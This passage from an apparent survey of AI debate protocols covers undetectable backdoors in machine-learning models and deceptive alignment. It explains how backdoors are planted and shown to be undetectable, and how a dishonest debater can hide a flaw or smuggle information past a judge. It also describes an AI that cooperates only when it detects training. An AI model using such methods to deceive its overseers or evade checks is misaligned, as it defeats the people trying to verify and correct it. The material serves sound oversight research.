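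If the debaters cooperate and don't randomize their choices, the lowest limit they can guarantee on their number of mistakes equals a quantity that Lechner and colleagues call the debate learning dimension. It is computed from a tree of all the ways the questions, arguments and verdicts could unfold. Since the debaters never learn which answers were wrong, the calculation has to track past mistakes under every rule that still fits the verdicts.

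Competing debaters can do much worse, as an example with a single question shows. The Proposer chooses between two arguments. The right one leads to the true answer whatever the Responder says, while the wrong one lets the Responder decide the verdict. In the worst case, the Responder loses every round whatever it does, so a Responder judged by its worst-case losses has no reason to try and may simply agree. One time in four, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the wrong argument, the Responder agrees, and the mistake continues forever. Scoring the Responder only on rounds it could have won reduces the expected number of mistakes in this example to at most 1.5.

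That scoring is not always enough. In another example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters that are optimal by the same measure can be wrong in half of all rounds. Some questions in that example force the Proposer to lose half its debates even when its answers are right, so guessing forever on one easy question doesn't make its worst-case record any worse. A sensible Proposer would learn the answer to that question after one round, so the example shows a gap in the optimality criterion more than a likely result of training.

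The results on misjudged debates are more worrying. For debaters with learning dimension $d$, Lechner and colleagues prove that $k$ wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to $kd$, and that a randomised strategy for cooperating debaters keeps the expected number to at most $16kd$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from $k$ corrupted ones, the error rate eventually approaches the rate of corruption. By contrast, in their 4,000-round construction with $d = 10$ and $k = 100$, an adversary that corrupts at most 2.5% of the verdicts makes the learner give about 1,000 wrong answers, or 25%.

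These theorems count mistakes, ignore computing time and allow an adversary to choose the questions, so they don't measure how hard it is to build a false argument on typical questions. An obfuscated argument also differs from a misjudged debate, because the judge may apply its rule correctly to everything the debaters said. The false answer survives because the honest debater couldn't find the reply that would have refuted it. The Responder that always agrees leaves the learner in much the same position, because the Proposer can't tell from a favourable verdict whether a better reply existed.

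## Undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models

A dishonest debater has the most freedom to plant a flaw in something it produced itself, such as a trained model. A backdoor is a hidden feature of a model that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answers. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient inspection, even one with access to all the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes). Planting such a flaw can take almost no extra computation. Whether flaws in arguments can be as easy to plant and as hard to detect depends on what the opposing debater knows and what it has to find.

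### What undetectable means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company keeps a key that lets it alter any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

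Formally, a backdoor consists of two programs. The first trains a classifier $\tilde h$, which answers 1 or −1, and also outputs a key. The second takes the key and an input $x$ and returns a nearby input $x'$ for which $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $A$ can tell $\tilde h$ from a classifier $h$ that an honest training program produced. For every constant $c$, this requires

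$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big| < \frac{1}{n^c}$$

once the security parameter $n$, which sets the level of security, is large enough. In the black-box version, $A$ can only submit inputs and see the answers. In the white-box version, it also sees the weights.

In a debate, the company might claim that no small change to an application reverses the model's decision. An opponent could refute this with a single application $x$ and a slightly changed version $x'$ that gets the opposite decision, which the judge would check by running the model on both.

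### A backdoor that opens with a signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a new valid signature, even after seeing many others. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

The altered classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the output the signer chose; otherwise, it gives the original classifier's output. An inspector who submits inputs will almost never hit on a valid signature, and any efficient way to find one would break the signature scheme. This works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature.

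An attacker who plants a backdoor has to generate one pair of keys, and the classifier has to check one signature per input. Goldwasser and colleagues describe signature schemes whose check fits into a network four layers deep. The check runs alongside the original network, so a network that already has four layers gets no deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite a network so that further training by gradient descent doesn't change it, though the rewritten network is a few times larger.

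Someone who reads the code may well recognise the signature check and conclude that there is a backdoor, but they still cannot efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This is close to an obfuscated argument. If a debater claims that the two classifiers always agree, an opponent who reads the code knows that this is false but can't give a counterexample. The claim has the same weakness as the factoring example, though, because the opponent can explain to the judge that valid signatures exist and what the classifier does with them.

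### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a method for training networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. These weights are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. The planter changes only the distribution from which the random weights are drawn, building a secret direction into it. Moving an input a fixed distance in that direction reverses the sign of nearly every cosine, which reverses the classifier's decision.

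The proof that nobody can detect this backdoor is a reduction. Anyone with an efficient test for it could take a set of vectors, use them as the random weights, train the output layer and run the test. The result would show whether the vectors came from the ordinary bell-curve distribution or from the one with a secret direction. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient way to tell these distributions apart would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice. A similar construction for another common type of unit, the ReLU, relies on the difficulty of finding planted cliques.

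Planting this backdoor takes almost no extra work, since the company changes only the source of the random numbers. Even if the bank demanded proof that the company ran the right program on the right data, the backdoored model would pass unless the bank also checked the random numbers.

The construction has drawbacks for the planter. Anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can subtract them to get the key. Altering fewer of the numbers in an input also weakens security. If each input consists of a million numbers, the planter can choose a key that alters only 100 of them, but the lattice problem protecting it then has only about 100 dimensions, which is small for cryptography.

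An opponent may not need the backdoor's key to find a counterexample. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently outdo the planter at producing misleading inputs for the lattice-based version. In a debate, any counterexample refutes the claim, whether or not the planter put it there. A proof that the planted flaw is hard to find therefore doesn't show that finding a counterexample is hard, unless the proof also covers the flaws that were already there.

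### Extensions to deeper networks

The 2022 white-box results cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) names these as the main limits of the 2022 results and extends the approach behind the ReLU construction to image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also deals with modern image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, its backdoors withstood several defences in experiments.

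A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues covers language models too. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a rewritten version came from. Current obfuscation methods of this kind are far too slow to use. The construction also requires honest models to contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary models do not.

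Bogdanov and colleagues' construction works for deep networks whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, whose first layer is a fixed random table that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, and whose remaining layers can't stretch or shrink distances too much. The planter obtains a secret vector $z$ such that $x$ and $x + z$ produce almost the same output for every $x$. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without $z$ can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The planter's advantage grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$.

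Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely detect this backdoor if the first layer compresses its input heavily. When that layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, the distributions of honest and altered networks differ by only about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing this difference to 1% would require 10,000 inputs for each output, so the guarantee is weak for moderate compression.

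Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody knows where they are. A debater could train such a network honestly and falsely claim that it has no such pairs. This is an obfuscated argument in the strict sense, and nobody has to plant a backdoor to make it. The false claim about sums of columns in a random table works in much the same way, but here the table is part of a network that can do useful work.

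### Judging one suspicious input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step game in which the defender receives one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger, meaning the input that activates the backdoor. This is easier than having to find the trigger.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from a known class. The functions answer 0 or 1.
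2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from the same class that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. An attacker who could choose it could also swap the roles of the clean and altered functions, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

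With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. If this dimension is $d$, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about $1 - d\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor, and never less than one half. The defender can therefore win reliably when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

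The defender relearns the function from small samples of the function's answers. When $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the defender draws about 200,000 inputs, looks up the function's answers on them, and uses only this sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The sample has at most about a one in five chance of including an input where the clean and altered functions disagree. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. The proof bounds the defender's error at about 1.5% in this example.

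The general learning method takes exponential time. For classes that a computer can learn efficiently, the defender can use the same strategy in polynomial time. But efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the clean function is an obfuscated program whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The altered program gives the wrong answer on one input out of $2^n$, and it contains a reduced key that reveals nothing about the right answer there. An efficient defender who has the whole program and the exact input can do barely better than guess at random. With the full key, the defender could win by computing the right answer.

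Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf with an answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random bits, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the clean and altered trees disagree on at most one input in $2^{60}$. If the trigger reaches its leaf after $a$ tests in the clean tree and $b$ in the altered one, at least one input in $2^{a+b}$ reaches the same two leaves. The trees disagree on all those inputs, so $a + b$ must be at least 60. A random trigger has less than about a one in a million chance of needing 30 or more tests in the clean tree, so it almost always needs more than 30 in the altered tree. The defender can then detect it just by counting the tests.

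Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They hoped a similar defence might work for logical formulas, where a backdoor might show up as an unusual combination of inputs to some gate. Thomas Read found a counterexample, a formula that errs on a single input even though every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. Each gate looks ordinary, and a dishonest debater would want the same of each step in its argument.

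### Backdoors that come from labels alone

Many practical attacks insert mislabelled examples into the training data rather than tampering with the weights or random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what such attacks can hide. If training on labelled examples gives a model a rule for recognising new triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training program and recover the rule as accurately. If no efficient program can learn the rule from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning the training data.

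Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. On an easy rule, which depended on one secret position in the list, attackers reached 86–94% accuracy and defenders 85–93%. On a harder rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50%. The attackers' models memorised most of their training examples for the harder rule but learned nothing that worked on new lists.

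The result assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to get. In another experiment, a trigger was any text that contained all of several secret strings, and the defender had to search the attacker's model for likely examples. With three to eight strings, this defender needed roughly three times as many examples as one with correct labels. Most runs with ten strings failed even with 10,000 examples.

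Recognising triggers can also be easier than producing them, just as checking a digital signature is easier than forging one. An opponent who has recovered the rule may therefore still have no counterexample to show a judge. The result also does not affect the 2022 constructions, which hide the backdoor through the network's structure or random numbers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

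A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s called random self-reducibility. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but may give a wrong answer for 7 + 5. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 7 + 40, which is 47, and for 5 − 40, which is 65 modulo 100. The user then asks for 47 + 65 and gets 12, without asking for 7 + 5. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of all questions, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong. A majority vote over 201 repetitions is wrong less than one time in a thousand.

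The 2024 paper applies this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The user can compute the answer for one input from the model's answers for several random-looking inputs, which are unlikely to activate the backdoor. For another group of functions, including shallow decision trees, the user can produce an entire clean model. These methods require only queries to the model and no assumptions about how the attacker altered it. They guarantee answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, though the answer for a particular input may still be wrong.

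These defences need assumptions about the correct answers, such as that they follow a simple polynomial, and loan decisions may not. A more general defence, which the 2022 paper analyses, is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. But the user has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the defence can make larger ones. An attacker who cares about one particular input can also corrupt all the inputs around it.

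Where such methods work, a judge could get a reliable answer from a dishonest system without anyone finding a flaw. Prover-estimator debate has a similar aim. The honest debater in an obfuscated argument already knows the right answer, so it would gain a way to convince the judge. The method doesn't depend on how well the attacker hid the flaw, but it requires the subject to have enough mathematical structure.

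### How far the analogy goes

Backdoors show that reading every part of an object may not reveal what is wrong with it. But reading every weight of a network is different from checking every step of an argument. Each step is a claim, so someone who checks them all finds the false one, whereas a single weight is neither true nor false. The false claim is about the network's behaviour on all inputs, and for inputs of 1,000 bits, checking it directly means running the network $2^{1000}$ times.

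The theorems also differ in what the opponent knows and what remains hard for it.

| Case | What the opponent has | What it cannot efficiently do |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated argument | The argument, and knowledge that its conclusion is false | Find the false step |
| Signature backdoor | The code, which may show that there is a backdoor | Find an input that activates it |
| Random-feature backdoor | All the weights | Tell whether there is a backdoor |
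| Obfuscated circuit | The program and the suspicious input | Tell whether the answer to that input is wrong |

The signature backdoor is the closest match to an obfuscated argument. It gives the weakest guarantee against detection, but obfuscated arguments don't need to be undetectable. The obfuscated circuit goes further than debate requires, because even someone who knows where to look cannot confirm the error, so a judge couldn't rule on it if the opponent pointed to it.

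A backdoored loan model is right about nearly all ordinary applications, so a debate about one of them would usually reach the correct result. An obfuscated argument, by contrast, gives the wrong answer to the question under debate. Backdoors matter most for claims about every possible input, such as the claim that a model will never help with a certain crime.

If one debater trained the model, its opponent might get the key by reading that debater's activations or questioning it, as with other planted flaws. A better safeguard would be for the judge to supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the debater used them. The 2022 paper suggests this for companies that train models for clients. It warns that producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and that the approach doesn't easily extend to companies that also design the training method.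 If an outside company trained the model, neither debater has the key, so questioning them would not reveal it.

Some hidden behaviour may arise without anyone planting it. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. Their defences depend on a random trigger, and they note that deceptive alignment has no equivalent. They also doubt that relearning the function would help, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. However, the developers would have the full record of training, which might be enough to reveal the trigger, as the full key does in the circuit construction. A debater that builds its argument from undecided propositions has no comparable record to hand over.

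## Writing the whole argument out

The rules of doubly-efficient debate require one debater to write down every step of its reasoning, and its opponent finds a false step by redoing the work. Building a false argument then takes about as much work as refuting it. But an honest debater also has to write out its whole argument in steps a person could judge, which can take far more computation than answering the question.

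### One wrong step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced these rules in the 2023 paper that defines completeness and soundness for debate. They model the human judge as a judgment oracle, a black box that answers one simple question per query. The debate is about the output of a program, and the program can be a set of instructions in plain language. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The program searches the literature, discards studies with clear methodological flaws, keeps only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyses those trials. The oracle judges whether a study has a clear flaw.

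Debater A claims that the program's output is "yes", and debater B disputes this.

1. A writes a transcript of the entire run, including its prediction of the judge's answer to every query.
2. B names one step where A went wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it isn't.

Only the last step needs a real person, because the debaters predict what a person would say.

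Suppose the program takes $T$ steps and each query to the oracle has length $l$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs $O(T \log T)$ time, meaning at most a constant times $T \log T$. The judge needs $O(l \log T)$ time and a constant number of queries.

To prove this, suppose first that A is honest. Then every step is correct, and B has no error to point to. If A is lying, its transcript must contain an error, because a correct run would end in "no". B runs the program and names the first entry that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, just as a debater could find a wrong remainder in the Fermat test for 8051. The factor $\log T$, which is about 33 for ten billion steps, accounts for keeping track of positions in the transcript.

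A lying debater has to write $T$ entries, which takes at least $T$ steps. Searching can therefore take at most about $\log T$ times as many steps as building, up to a constant factor. Extra computing power doesn't help the liar because it can't make a wrong step correct.

The liar also can't retreat to a different argument, because the rules fix the program in advance. If the program is a Fermat test, A has to write out a Fermat test. One version of the rules does give A some freedom, by letting it first propose a solution, such as a research plan with a justification, which the program then checks. A could propose the interval argument that RSA-2048 is prime. But its transcript would have to show the check of every interval, with around $2^{1024}$ possible factors, which nobody could write out. (This version of the theorem gives the honest debater a good solution for free, so it doesn't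 count the cost of finding one.)

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why a second debater is so useful when the judge is a black box. If the program's output depends on every answer from the judge being right, someone checking the work of a single untrusted system has to check them all. If an opponent names the wrong answer, only that one has to be checked. But debate assumes that the two systems have equal abilities, that they have a reason to argue, and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues think these assumptions may be unrealistic, and they construct proofs that need only one system when the output stays correct despite a small fraction of wrong answers.

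### When judges disagree

People give different answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the judge as a random draw from a population. If three quarters of people would say a caffeine study has a clear flaw, the oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.75. The program's output is then random too, and A claims that the program outputs "yes" with probability at least two thirds.

This debate goes one step at a time. A states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is a 1, say 0.75. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the entry is 1. The result is uniformly random if either number is, so neither side can control it. If B thinks A's probability is wrong, it stops the debate,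 and the judge estimates the true probability by asking the disputed question many times.

Small errors can add up in such a debate. An error of $1/T$ in each probability is too small to detect, but over $T$ steps it could change the result. The theorem therefore requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small changes in the judge's answers can affect the output. A program $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at oracle $O$ if, for every other oracle $O'$,

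$$\sup_x \big|\Pr[M^{O}(x) = 1] - \Pr[M^{O'}(x) = 1]\big| < K \sup_z \big|\Pr[O(z) = 1] - \Pr[O'(z) = 1]\big|.$$

Here $x$ is an input and $z$ is a question to the judge. If the probability of each answer changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of a "yes" output changes by less than $K\varepsilon$.

Suppose 1,000 people each answer a yes-or-no question. A program that reports one randomly chosen person's answer has a $K$ of about 1, while a program that reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd has a $K$ of about 1,000. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of flipping, the first program is wrong 0.1% of the time and the second 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is almost meaningless to ask people for a result as fragile as the second one.

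With this condition, the honest debater needs $O(K^2 T \log T)$ time and wins with probability at least three fifths, and the judge makes $O(K^2)$ queries.

The number of queries doesn't depend on $T$, but the constant is large. For $K = 1$, the judge must ask the disputed question $192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100$ times, or about 20 million, to test whether A's stated probability is off by 1/600. A sharper statistical bound would reduce this to about three million. With the published constants, these rules reduce the number of queries for a program that makes ten billion only if $K$ is below about 22. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with somewhat different constants.

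This is a problem for the paper's other main example, a legal contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. If a contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if every passage is, $K$ is about 1,000. Settling one disputed passage would then take about 20 trillion judgements. If all lawyers gave the same answer about every passage, the first theorem would apply and one judgement would be enough. So the guarantee for uncertain judges suits conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence better than conclusions that need every step to hold.

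The Lipschitz condition is an early form of the stability condition that prover-estimator debate requires. It covers the whole program and assumes that the judge's answers vary independently. The stability condition applies to each split of a claim into subclaims and allows correlated errors.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that, because the judge tolerates small errors, A can also bias its stated probabilities slightly, still win, and use the bias to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so A can convey more in a longer transcript. The verdict is still correct, so this is a different problem from obfuscation.

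### Ten billion steps for a one-second answer

In these theorems, $T$ is the length of an argument that a person could judge. An AI system may reach the answer much faster by its own methods. For example, it may have learned a shortcut from most of its training data, and justifying that shortcut to a person could mean going back through the data.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a reason to think this difference is limited. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, one computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement is also a computation, an argument written for people should be only polynomially longer than the AI's reasoning. But polynomial growth such as $n^{100}$ would still make the argument far too long.

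Even a quadratic difference adds a lot of computing time. Suppose an AI answers a question in $10^5$ steps, and each step relies on a separate judgement that takes another $10^5$ steps to justify to a person. The full argument then has $10^{10}$ steps. If the AI performs $10^5$ steps a second, it answers in one second but needs about 28 hours to write out the argument. If the factor of $\log T$ applies in full, this becomes 38 days. Answering 100,000 training questions would take 28 hours, but writing out the arguments for them would take 317 years, even without the $\log T$ factor.

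Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the debate to continue after training, without human judges. Users would trust A's answer if B found no fault with it. The debaters would therefore have to write out a full argument for every question users ask.

Under these rules, building the argument, searching it and checking it in full each take about $10^{10}$ steps. Debate still saves human effort, because a person judges one step instead of ten billion, but not computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that this is a significant sacrifice compared with recursive debate, where the debaters expand only the parts in dispute.

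### A second oracle

To study how debaters could use their own shortcuts, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a second oracle. The first, $H$, still represents human judgement, and the second, $D$, represents what the debaters can work out with their learned heuristics. Each oracle answers 0, 1 or $\bot$, which means "I don't know". $D$ can answer every question that $H$ can, and some that $H$ can't. Whenever $D$ answers 0 or 1, a program that queries only $H$ can reproduce the answer, though this may take many more steps. In the example, that program takes $10^5$ steps.

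The debate now has two stages.

1. A writes out its own short reasoning, including the answers it claims to get from $D$.
2. B names one step as wrong.
3. If that step is an answer from $D$, A writes out the longer calculation that justifies it to a person.
4. B names one step of that calculation, and the judge checks it.

A writes $2 \times 10^5$ steps instead of $10^{10}$, which is 50,000 times fewer. The reduction is larger with more levels. If the reasoning at each of $k$ levels takes $t$ steps, the debaters write about $kt$ steps instead of $t^k$. For $t = 10^5$ and three levels, this is $3 \times 10^5$ steps instead of $10^{15}$.

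A liar can defeat these rules with questions that $D$ can't answer. It fills its short reasoning with 100,000 such questions and makes up the answers so that only one is false and neither side knows which, as with the intervals in the factoring debate. B has a one in 100,000 chance of picking the false answer. If B picks any other, A can write out a correct justification and win. To be sure of finding the false answer, B has to work through the long calculation for every question.

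The table compares the costs, leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming that a calculation of $10^5$ steps can settle each question.

| Debate | Build cost of the lie | Search cost |
|---|---|---|
| A writes out the full argument | $10^{10}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Two stages, and $D$ can answer every question | $2 \times 10^5$ | $2 \times 10^5$ |
| Two stages, and $D$ can answer none of them | $2 \times 10^5$ | $10^{10}$ |

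In the last row, the number of search steps grows as the square of the number of build steps, as with Merkle's puzzles. Each further level of recursion multiplies the search steps by another $10^5$ but adds only another $10^5$ steps to the build. Recursion thus reduces the computation an honest debater needs, but it also reduces the computation needed to build a lie.

Splitting a claim is not enough to hide a lie. The 2023 paper also describes a debate in which A gives the state of the program halfway through its run, B says which half contains an error, and they repeat this until one step is left. B can always choose correctly because it can run either half itself. The liar in the two-stage debate succeeds only because it is allowed to claim answers that nobody knows.

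The original theorem excludes this by assuming that both debaters can predict the judge's answer to every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this assumption may overestimate AI systems, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. Suppose all $10^{10}$ steps need human judgement and B mispredicts one answer in a thousand. B would then disagree with about ten million correct entries as well as the false one. Unless it could tell which of its predictions were unreliable, it would again have to guess.

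### Challenge questions

To fix this, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* lets B challenge a fresh copy of A with a question built from an answer B already knows. For example, B can multiply two new primes and ask the copy to factor the product. If the copy fails, B can move the debate to that question. Otherwise, B has to attack one of A's original answers.

In the factoring debate, B chooses an interval and asks whether it contains a factor of the new product. If it does, a copy that always answers "no" is wrong. Such a copy would be right about nearly all the original intervals, which is why guessing among them was hopeless for B. A copy that guessed "yes" half the time would still fail in half of all debates, which is often enough to train on.

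The repair works only if B can plant answers and A cannot tell B's questions from the real ones.

The hash puzzle with a fixed target shows how much computation planting can take. In this puzzle, a hash function $h$ turns two 64-bit strings into one, and the solver is given a random $x$ and must find a $w$ that makes $h(x, w)$ all zeros. If $h$ behaves like a random function, about 37% of the possible strings $x$ have no solution, so a liar can plausibly claim that a particular one has none. To create a challenge, B needs a random-looking $x$ and a $w$ that solves it. The obvious method is to try pairs until one works, which takes about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ evaluations on average, or 213 days at a trillion a second. Creating a puzzle with a known solution therefore takes at least as much work as solving one that has a solution.

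If the question can use any target $y$, B can pick $x$ and $w$ at random and compute $y = h(x, w)$ with one evaluation of $h$. Without $w$, nobody can efficiently distinguish $x$ and $y$ from two unrelated random strings, so this variant meets both requirements.

The second requirement can fail even when planting is easy. With the simplest way of planting a solution in a 3-SAT formula, a majority vote over the clauses reveals the hidden values. A copy of A could run this vote on every question, answer B's questions correctly and pass the challenge, although the vote would be useless on the questions in A's original argument. In the factoring debate, B has to draw its primes from the same distribution as the primes behind the original number. If B picked two primes that were very close together, for example, the copy could factor their product by looking for a difference of two squares.

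The hardest problem is what to do when the copy answers "I don't know". A might claim to know the factors of the original number for some special reason, such as having multiplied them itself. That would explain why a fresh copy can't factor a different number.

If the rules count "I don't know" as a failure, a dishonest B can use it against an honest A that has special knowledge of the original number, which damages completeness. If the answer carries no penalty, every copy of a dishonest A can give it, and B again has to guess among 100,000 answers, which damages soundness. The researchers could not make the protocol work without a usable way to state that the new questions are about as hard for A as the original ones.

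In debates about icebergs, even the first requirement would be hard to meet. B would have to invent a question about ice and water that it could answer but an equally capable copy of A could not, and the question would have to look like the subclaims already under discussion. Later recursive protocols, including prover-estimator debate and the rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), replace challenge questions with a limit on how sensitive the honest side's argument may be to errors in its subclaims.

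## Prover-estimator debate: winning without finding the flaw

In recursive debate as described so far, the opponent of a false argument has to pick a subclaim to attack, and it usually loses if it can't tell which one is false. Prover-estimator debate gives that choice to the side making the argument. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side knows where the flaw is, the prover can't do this reliably, so it gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

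Brown-Cohen and colleagues published these rules in 2025 and corrected part of the theory in a revision of July 2026.

### One round

The debate is about a yes-or-no question. The prover states its answer, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw turns this probability into a "yes" or a "no", and the prover gets a small reward if the draw agrees with its answer. Each round then has six steps.

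1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. These can depend on the answers to earlier subclaims, so together they cover all $2^q$ combinations of true and false.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true.
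5. The prover gains or loses points, and the estimator's score changes by the opposite amount.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

The prover's reward in step 5 is

$$\rho^{-k} \cdot a \cdot (m - p).$$

Here $p$ is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and $m$ is 1 if the draw makes that claim true and 0 if not. The prover's statement in step 1 sets $a$ to −1 for "too high", 1 for "too low" and 0 for "about right". The number $k$ counts down from $d$ to 0, and $\rho$ measures how sensitive arguments may be to errors in their subclaims.

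Suppose the estimator gave the current claim a probability of 30% and the prover called this too low. Leaving aside the factor $\rho^{-k}$, the prover gains 0.7 if the draw makes the claim true and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. On average it gains only if the new probabilities imply that the claim is more than 30% likely, in which case the estimator has contradicted itself in the direction the prover predicted.

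In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the random draw. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so the prover can't adapt its evidence to the path the debate took.

Later rounds count for more. With $\rho = 2$ and ten levels, the reward for the opening answer is 1/2048, the first round has a weight of 1/1024, and the last has a weight of 1.

### A flaw that neither side can find

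Suppose the prover defends a false claim with five subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side has any idea which. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 80%. The prover will most likely pick a true one, and the estimator's probability for it will be off by 1/5.

The prover still can't gain from this error on average. If the judge ruled on the chosen subclaim immediately, a prover that had called 80% too low would gain 0.2 four times out of five and lose 0.8 the fifth time, for an average of zero. Calling 80% too high would also average zero.

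If the prover splits the chosen subclaim in the same way, each new subclaim has a 1/25 chance of being false. The estimator now gives each one a 96% probability of being true, so its error on a true subclaim is 1/25. These probabilities agree with the earlier 80%, because they leave an 80% chance that all five new subclaims are true. With $q$ subclaims per split, the error is $1/q$ after one split and $1/q^2$ after two. With five subclaims per split, the error after ten splits is about one ten-millionth.

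The debate over whether 8051 is prime would go the same way. A Fermat test shows that the number is composite, so the estimator gives the answer "prime" a probability of zero. It then spreads its doubt over the claims about the four intervals, for instance by giving each claim a probability of 75%. The same reply works for RSA-2048. The prover's argument takes as little computation to build as before, but the estimator no longer has to search for a factor.

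### The two guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for honest provers and another that limits what dishonest ones can earn.

For completeness, the prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument correctly, and each split must be stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. An honest prover can then expect a payoff of at least

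$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

however much computation the estimator uses. If each of the two conditions fails for at most a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, the guarantee covers at least a fraction $1 - 2\gamma$.

Soundness requires neither condition. For every prover strategy $A$ and every tolerance $\eta > 0$, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[A \text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

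and whose size is

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the length of the question in bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, each of which may query the prover's strategy.

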